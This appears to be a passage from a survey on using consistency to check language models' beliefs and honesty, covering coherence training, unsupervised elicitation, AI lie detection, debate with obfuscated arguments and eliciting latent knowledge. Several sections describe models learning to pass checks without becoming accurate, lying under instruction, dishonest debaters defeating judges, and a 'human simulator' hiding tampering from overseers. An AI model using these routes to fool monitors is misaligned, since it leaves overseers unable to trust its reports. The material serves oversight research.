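The researchers trained the smaller model on questions whose outcomes were already known. They penalized it about equally for inaccurate forecasts on the original questions, for inconsistent forecasts within a group, and for moving far from GPT-5.1's forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 questions that the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations fell by between 82% and 90%, depending on the rule.

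A perfectly coherent forecaster has the same Brier score on a question as on its opposite. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their opposites. After the correction, the scores were 0.138 and 0.141.

The researchers also removed parts of the method and tried simpler methods. The third column of this table covers opposites and sets of alternatives, and the last covers the chains.

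| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, opposites and alternatives | Change in violations, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
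| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection removed every violation but improved accuracy much less than the full method. Projection is guaranteed to lower the total squared error across the whole group of questions, but the researchers calculated the Brier score only for the original ones.

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from combining several separate attempts to research an event and from training on past outcomes, rather than from consistency. The model was just as accurate when the researchers removed the penalty for inconsistency, and about as accurate when it read ten forecasts of one question instead of forecasts of related ones. A plain average of ten forecasts was not significantly less accurate than the full method. The penalty made the forecasts far more consistent without measurably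 reducing their accuracy. That consistency is useful in itself to someone who has to act on several forecasts at once.

### Training a model on the implications of its statements

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, change the model itself. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. A model may have learned a fact without its consequences, so the method makes the model work out the consequences and then trains it on them:

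1. The model writes some statements, or the researchers supply them. These are the seeds.
2. For each seed, the model writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
3. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true, without looking at the others.
4. A program considers every way of marking the statements true or false. It rules out those in which the seed is true but one of its implications is false, or in which the seed and a statement it contradicts are both true. From the rest, it chooses the one with the highest probability, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the individual marks.
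5. The researchers train the model on the statements marked true. For tests of fact-checking, they also train it to call the others false.

The fourth step is to decide which answer to change. In the table, two imaginary models each give a probability of 0.6 to the false statement that Meiji was the last emperor of Japan. Model A is right about the related facts, but Model B is wrong about them too.

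| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Meiji was the last emperor of Japan (seed) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Japan has had no emperor since 1912 (implied by the seed) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hirohito was emperor of Japan in 1941 (contradicts the seed) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| *Highest probability with the seed marked true* | 0.003 | 0.513 |
| *Highest probability with the seed marked false* | 0.342 | 0.342 |

For Model A, marking the seed true means accepting the implied statement and rejecting the one about Hirohito, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.003. Marking the seed false gives the higher score, 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.342, so the method corrects the error. For Model B, the same method marks the false seed as true and trains the model to assign it a higher probability.

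The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using true and false claims about people, places and things. With a few examples in its prompt, the model classified 71.7% of the claims correctly. After training on statements it had generated and labeled itself, it classified 83.5% correctly. When the researchers skipped the fourth step, the consistency check, the figure after training was 77.5%.

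However, training the model only on seeds that it considered probable, without any implications, gave 80.0%, which is not significantly worse than 83.5%. The results were similar for 250 pairs of conflicting claims, such as one that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and one that she grew up in Scotland. The original model called both claims true in 34% of the pairs. The full method reduced this to 19%, and training on the seeds alone reduced it to 20%.

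Implications made more difference when the researchers taught the model something new. After ordinary training on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the child of a given parent only 2% of the time, compared with 48% with the implications added. In another test, the researchers changed 1,000 facts and asked questions that depended on the changes, much as a change of prime minister changes who the prime minister's spouse is. The model answered 4% of these questions correctly after ordinary training and 15% with the implications. In both tests, the researchers supplied the seeds and told the program to treat them as true, so it never had to decide which statement was wrong.

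Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The seeds must be right with probability at least *p*, and seeing a correct related statement must multiply the model's chance of answering correctly by at least 1/*p*. For example, if 80% of the seeds are right and the model answers a question correctly half the time, a correct related statement must raise that to at least 62.5%. Model B would not meet the first condition for questions about Japanese emperors. They also warn that someone could use the method to teach a model false facts that are logically consistent with each other.

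### Penalizing incoherence without labels

Training usually needs *labels*, the correct answers to the training questions, but Andrews proposes training signals that don't require them. A program makes up a set of possible outcomes, such as rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York, and combines them into events. The model gives a probability for each event, and the penalty is the guaranteed profit from the best Dutch book against those probabilities. This penalty shrinks gradually as the probabilities approach coherence, so training can reduce it step by step.

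Andrews proposes a similar penalty for choices. Suppose tea costs £1 and coffee £2, and a model spends £5 on one tea and two coffees when two teas and one coffee would have cost £4. The next day the prices are swapped, and the model spends £5 on two teas and one coffee when its previous order would have cost £4. Each day it paid more than the other day's order would have cost, so no fixed set of tastes explains both choices. The contradiction disappears if the budgets are treated as 20% smaller, so the penalty is 0.2. A third penalty tests whether a single set of beliefs and tastes can explain a model's choices between uncertain payoffs.

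Andrews has not trained a model with any of these penalties. He intends them to supplement other training signals, because coherent beliefs can still be wrong. For example, a model that considered all possible outcomes equally likely, whatever the evidence, would have a Dutch book penalty of zero. Dragonevskiy's training experiment suggests that this danger remains even when a model also gets rewards for correct answers, since half of the runs produced coherent answers that no longer depended on the truth.

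### Finding what a model knows

A model's internal numbers may contain knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. The probes in earlier sections needed labelled answers to find it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find it without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for something inside the model that behaves as truth should.

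For each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, the method writes one text with the answer "yes" and another with "no". A probe reads the model's internal numbers for each text and gives the probability that the text is true. If those probabilities are p₁ and p₂, training adjusts the probe to minimize

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The penalty is 0.25 for answers of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1.

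Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. When one model's prompt contained wrongly answered questions, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall. The method sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, so the researchers scored the probes using whichever labelling was more accurate.

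The method assumes that few things inside a model other than truth behave this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 if a question contains an even number of letters, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 if it contains an odd number. The probabilities always add up to 1, and one is always zero, so the total penalty is zero.

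The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, but the researchers' experiments did. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for probes that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did no better than chance, but many identified the added word perfectly. When the researchers instead added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes learned Alice's opinion. Two simpler methods that use no consistency rule behaved similarly, which suggests all three methods find whatever is most prominent in the model's internal numbers. A model that has read a lot of human writing represents many people's opinions, and each person's opinions can be as consistent as the truth.

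Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement to consistency. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, looks for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The score of a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(label *i* given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

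where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. One of their examples shows what the first part adds. A model has to label four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logic requires only that each statement and its reverse get opposite labels, which leaves four possible sets. The model finds the labels easiest to predict from each other when honesty and correct code are both the more harmless options.

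Nobody can try every set of labels for thousands of statements, so the method searches step by step:

1. It labels eight statements at random.
2. It picks another statement and gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the existing ones.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score, which may mean changing the older label.
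4. It keeps the result if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, but less often as the search goes on, so that early mistakes don't trap it.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or an answer key. For contrast-consistent search, they report the best probe they found.

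| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (people) |

They also tried a task people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five people averaged 60% on the test questions, while a model trained on its own labels reached 80%, about the same as one trained on the correct labels.

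The method fails when the researchers want something the model has no reason to think of. They generated pairs of poems, treated the poem that mentioned the sun as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method's labels led to no better results than guessing. The researchers think predictability explains most of the method's success, but without the rule against contradictions, the method almost always gave every pair of replies the same label.

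*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. If the pretrained model assigns a set of answers a high joint probability, it can also encode that set briefly, so choosing the set resembles choosing the simplest explanation of some data. On this account, the information about what is true comes from the model's pretraining text. If much of that text repeats a mistake, the simplest set of answers may well include it.

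Later tests have had mixed results. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compared the method's labels with others that were equally accurate but less coherent. On two sets of opinion survey questions, models did about eight percentage points better with the coherent labels. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this and similar methods under less favourable conditions. Some datasets had a feature that was more prominent than truth, some were unbalanced, and some contained questions that the model could not answer and should have been unsure about. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several methods, or adding correct labels for easy questions, helped only partly.

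### When a model learns to pass the checks

Training a model to pass a check can make the check useless, because the model may learn to pass it without becoming more accurate. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong and that a consistency check catches 40% of the wrong ones. An overseer who discards every answer that fails the check accepts 18 wrong answers. The developers then train the model to be consistent, and only 25 of its 100 answers are wrong, but the check now catches just 3% of those. The overseer is worse off, accepting about 24 wrong answers even though the model has become more accurate.

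*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how easily a falsehood can pass a consistency check. In Choi's system, a model that reads a surprising passage generates questions about the mechanism and implications of what it has read, checks its answers against its existing knowledge, and trains on those that pass. Choi gave Qwen3-14B 20 passages about real discoveries too recent to be in its training data, and 19 containing plausible falsehoods. The model found no serious problem with 14 of the true passages (70%) and 13 of the false ones (68%), so passing was almost no evidence that a passage was true (likelihood ratio 1.02). Once the model has trained on the implications of a false passage, its later answers are more likely to agree with the falsehood, as they did for the implanted beliefs.

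In the experiments above where accuracy rose, something other than consistency provided information about the truth. Yuan and colleagues used the outcomes of past events. Deductive Closure Training relied on the model's estimates of whether each statement was true, and worked nearly as well on existing knowledge without any implications. Internal Coherence Maximization drew on what the model had learned from its original training text. Consistency can spread that information from questions a model gets right to related ones it gets wrong. It helps most with isolated errors like Model A's, and is likely to entrench an error if the model's beliefs about related facts are also wrong and consistent with the error.

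Developers who train a model for consistency can keep some rules out of the training and use them only for testing. ArbitrageForecaster did not improve on rules it hadn't targeted, which suggests that the remaining rules would still expose errors. Paleka and colleagues also suggest choosing rules at random during training, or using another model to find rules that the first is likely to break.

Andrews's penalty covers every rule of probability at once, which makes it harder to hold anything back for testing. An overseer would have to ask about events that were not used in training, or use an external test.

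## Testing a source that may be lying

A model with an implanted false belief answers related questions as if that belief were true, so its answers are naturally consistent. A liar knows the truth and has to keep it out of every answer. Many people therefore expect lies to be easier to expose than mistakes.

### Why lies should be hard to keep consistent

Suppose the landlord's tenant brings a friend, who confirms that the two of them spent January in a rented cottage by the sea. The landlord has never seen the cottage, but he can ask each of them separately what was on the kitchen wall. If they were there, he thinks they will give the same answer 80% of the time, allowing for poor memories. If they invented the trip, they have to guess, and he puts the chance of a match at 25%, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 3.2. Three matches on unrelated details have a combined ratio of about 33,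 which would raise his belief in their story from 50% to 97%.

The argument behind this test has three premises:

1. A lie has many consequences, so the liar has to invent other facts to support it.
2. The liar cannot foresee every question, so some of those facts have to be invented on the spot.
3. The questioner can check some of the answers, against records or against another witness.

All of them are weaker when the source knows more than the questioner.

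Most lies imply many other false claims, but a questioner can catch the liar only by recognizing one of them as false. An accountant who misstates a tax rule contradicts a dozen other rules, but a client who has never read them won't notice. Some lies imply very little else. If a tenant falsely says she thought about moving out in January, almost nothing else would have to be true for her claim to hold.

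An expert can foresee more of a layperson's questions than another expert's, because the layperson knows fewer things to ask. People also find it tiring to invent details quickly and remember them all, whereas a language model can write a long, coherent story in seconds and reread everything it has said. But an overseer, unlike a police interviewer, can return a model to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something else, and the model will have no record of the answers it gave in between.

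A questioner who knows less than the source can often check the answers only by comparing them with each other, which is an internal test. The landlord's questions about the cottage were useful because he put them to two witnesses who could not hear each other.

### Interviewing pairs of suspects

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested this method on people. They separately interviewed the members of each pair of liars or truth-tellers about a lunch the two said they had eaten together in a restaurant. The interviewer started with typical questions, which the researchers expected the liars to have prepared for. The interviewer then asked about the positions of things and the order of events, and asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant. The researchers predicted that two liars would agree less than two truth-tellers, but only on the unanticipated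 questions.

The results supported the prediction. According to the abstract, quoted in the blog post *What's a good trick for outsmarting liars?* (2011), agreement on the unanticipated questions correctly classified up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers, and the drawings worked particularly well. "Up to" means 80% is the figure for the best measure, so it probably overstates the test's accuracy a little. Even if the test is right about 80% of liars and 80% of truth-tellers, when only one suspect in ten is lying, 69% of those who fail are telling the truth.

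Unanticipated questions may do less when there is only one suspect. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a network computer, and others planned to install a harmless presentation program. Someone working with the researchers stopped them beforehand and asked about their plans, and those planning to install the virus gave a cover story. Neither human nor automated coding found any difference in plausibility or detail between the liars' answers and the truth-tellers'. The unanticipated questions produced longer answers, but the liars had no partner whose answers could contradict theirs.

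### Asking language models unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, looked for a way to detect lies without knowing the truth or seeing a model's internal numbers. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. When they told GPT-3.5 to lie, it stood by its lies in its answers to more than 80% of follow-up questions, and it never admitted lying when asked, "Did you just lie?"

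So they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie. Of these, 24 were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and 10 were about facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The remaining 14 had no clear answer, and one of them was in an invented language. Before each question, they returned the model to the same point in the conversation. They then trained a simple statistical program on about 1,800 examples to predict from the 48 answers whether the model had lied.

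The program relies on a side effect of lying, which is that the model then answers other questions differently. It doesn't test the consequences of the lie, because nothing about Venezuela follows from a false statement about the Eiffel Tower. The table shows how well the program separated lies from honest answers, where an AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
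| GPT-3.5, told to lie, new questions | close to 1 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Alpaca and Vicuna (two smaller models), told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 playing a role with a motive to lie, such as a salesman | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggested | 0.42 |

The program did worst on lies nobody had asked for, the ones an overseer would most like to catch. Using the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of its answers raised the result from 0.42 to 0.74.

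Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the program's score correlated closely with how likely the model was to lie again (0.84 to 0.96). The program could wrongly flag a model that had instructions to lie but hadn't yet lied, and it could miss a lie if the model then had instructions to be truthful. A source that lies about one thing and is otherwise honest is therefore harder to catch. In the role-playing tests, the factual questions alone had an AUROC of only 0.53, since a salesman who lies about a phone's battery has no reason to lie about Venezuela. The questions without clear answers scored 0.81 in those tests when the program used the probabilities. The researchers don't know why, and they warn that more capable models may need a different method.

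A newer test, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), looks for deception when the prompt gives no reason to deceive. It compares a model's answers to related questions and needs no ground truth. In one example, a model correctly answers "Intel" to one question but answers "AMD" to a related question that hints at AMD. A contradiction alone would not show deception, because models also contradict themselves when they are unsure, so the test also measures whether the answers consistently lean towards one side. Even a consistent lean could have a cause other than deception, such as a tendency to follow hints.

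### Letting a second model ask the questions

An overseer who doesn't know what to ask could get help from a system that does. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A person then judges which system gave the most true and useful information. If one debater lies, the other can point to the consequence that exposes the lie. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

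*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and a second says that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by citing a library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

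In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debates between people and found that the dishonest side often escaped by using vague wording. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are really four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the lower range, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the upper one. Each count sounds right, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

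The researchers' remedy was *cross-examination*. With AI debaters, the organizers save a copy of the debater when it makes its claim. The opponent can later ask this copy which range the 5 belongs to. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has attacked or of the original's later answers. If the two give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. If both put the 5 in the lower range, the opponent attacks the count for the upper one.

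This resembles the restaurant interviews, but agreement is weaker evidence here because two copies of a model may well invent the same room, while two people inventing a restaurant separately would probably draw different ones. A model can likewise repeat the same mistake every time it is sampled. Cross-examination is useful mainly because it commits a debater to one meaning, which an opponent can then attack.

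### Arguments in which nobody can find the error

The opponent also has to know which part to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*, which splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which is false. They credit Barnes (2020) with identifying the problem and note that it arose naturally in experiments.

Their example, about prime numbers, begins with a consequence test. If an odd number x is prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation proves this without finding its factors, 3 and 5. Better versions of the test work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but no one knows an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

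Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The smaller factor must lie below the number's square root. The debater divides that range into four parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent has run a primality test and knows that one of the four claims is false, but has to guess which. The debater then divides the chosen part into four again. After five rounds, the opponent has only one chance in 1,024 of having picked the false claim every time. The judge will therefore almost always see a true statement and decide in favour of the dishonest debater.

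In *Prover-estimator debate*, the prover still splits its claim into parts, but the estimator only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a human judge settles the last round. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the error and loses points if it was wrong.

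In the example, the estimator can give each of the four claims a 75% chance. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either. If it picks a claim at random and calls the figure too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

On average it gains nothing. In this kind of debate, an argument fails unless the prover can show that the estimator's doubts are wrong, whereas in the older kind the opponent had to find the flaw to defeat it.

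This change also hurts honest provers, because an estimator can assign a small chance of error to each step of a correct argument. Suppose an argument has 60 steps, all of which must be right, and the estimator gives each a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one step is wrong is 45%. If no two errors occur together, it is 60%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if the probability that each part is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. For the 60-step chain, ρ is 60.

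Their example of a stable argument is that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies did. At least 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number wrong is 0.4. The chance that 10 or more are wrong can't exceed 0.4/10, or 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. This argument has a ρ of 4.

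They prove that a prover with a stable argument wins if it can correctly answer every question about the parts. They also prove that an honest estimator can, on average, hold a dishonest prover to a low score, using computation comparable to the prover's. The second guarantee also covers unstable arguments, so instability may cause the judge to reject a true claim but doesn't help a liar. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, but the July 2026 version corrects this. The bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each part added to a step, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

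### A model that reports what people would believe

Debate works on knowledge that a system can justify step by step. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out that a model may also have learned things from data that nobody can put into steps. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose video looks best to people. One plan might end with a convincing fake on the pedestal. A model that correctly predicts the video of the fake presumably has information that the diamond is gone, and the overseer would like to ask about it.

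Training the model to answer questions about situations that people fully understand may not make it honest about other situations. Christiano and colleagues describe two models that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the model knows into words. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the same video. If people understand every training example, the two give identical answers in training, so their scores can't distinguish them. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats them.

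A person lying about a restaurant has to invent the room one detail at a time. The human simulator avoids this difficulty because it takes all its answers from a complete picture of the world, the overseer's own. If she asks whether anyone has opened the case, or whether the stone on the pedestal would scratch glass, its answers follow from her belief that the diamond is there. They agree with each other and with everything she can see. She uses the same beliefs to work out what else would have to be true, so the human simulator passes every test of this kind that she can set.

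She could compare two nearly identical cases in which somebody tampers with the camera, but a person would notice it in only one. A model that reports only the noticeable tampering looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that training against such comparisons might produce a model that gives whatever answers look consistent to a person. They suspect this is always possible, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight", because looking consistent might take more computation than being honest.

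Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible is dishonest. Feedback on behaviour alone also cannot guarantee an honest model when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. For example, an engineer may correctly label every program in a training set but overlook subtler faults elsewhere. The labels alone don't determine whether a model learns to predict which programs work or which ones the engineer would approve.

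### Replies to the human-simulator problem

These results show that training can go wrong, but not how often it does. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case, and consider it plausible that honest translation is the most natural way for a model to answer. The theorem about perfect feedback likewise rules out only certainty. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any model over others that perform equally well, so developers could try to change the method. For instance, they could favour models that answer with less computation, although Christiano and colleagues found possible cases in which the human simulator would need less.

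Developers could also look inside the model. A human simulator must contain a description of how people think, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* presents proposals to recognize one by this feature. One idea is to train another model to predict people's behaviour from the suspect model's internal numbers. If the predictions are unusually good, the suspect model may be simulating people. But people are right about most ordinary things, so an honest model's knowledge of the world would also help to predict what they believe.

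The most direct reply is to measure a consequence without relying on the model. The vault's owner can have a jeweller test how well the stone conducts heat. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so the test would expose a glass copy even if the model's answers were all consistent.

It helps if the model has to answer before anyone chooses what to measure. Suppose the overseer can list 20 measurable consequences of a claim, and 4 of them would fail if the claim were false. Measuring 3 of the 20 at random would expose a false claim 51% of the time, and measuring 10 would expose it 96% of the time.

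Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. They consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it, and sensors may not be enough if that system is very capable and has a complicated plan. The overseer's list may also leave out the consequences that matter. For example, moissanite, a common imitation of diamond, conducts heat so well that it often passes the jeweller's test.
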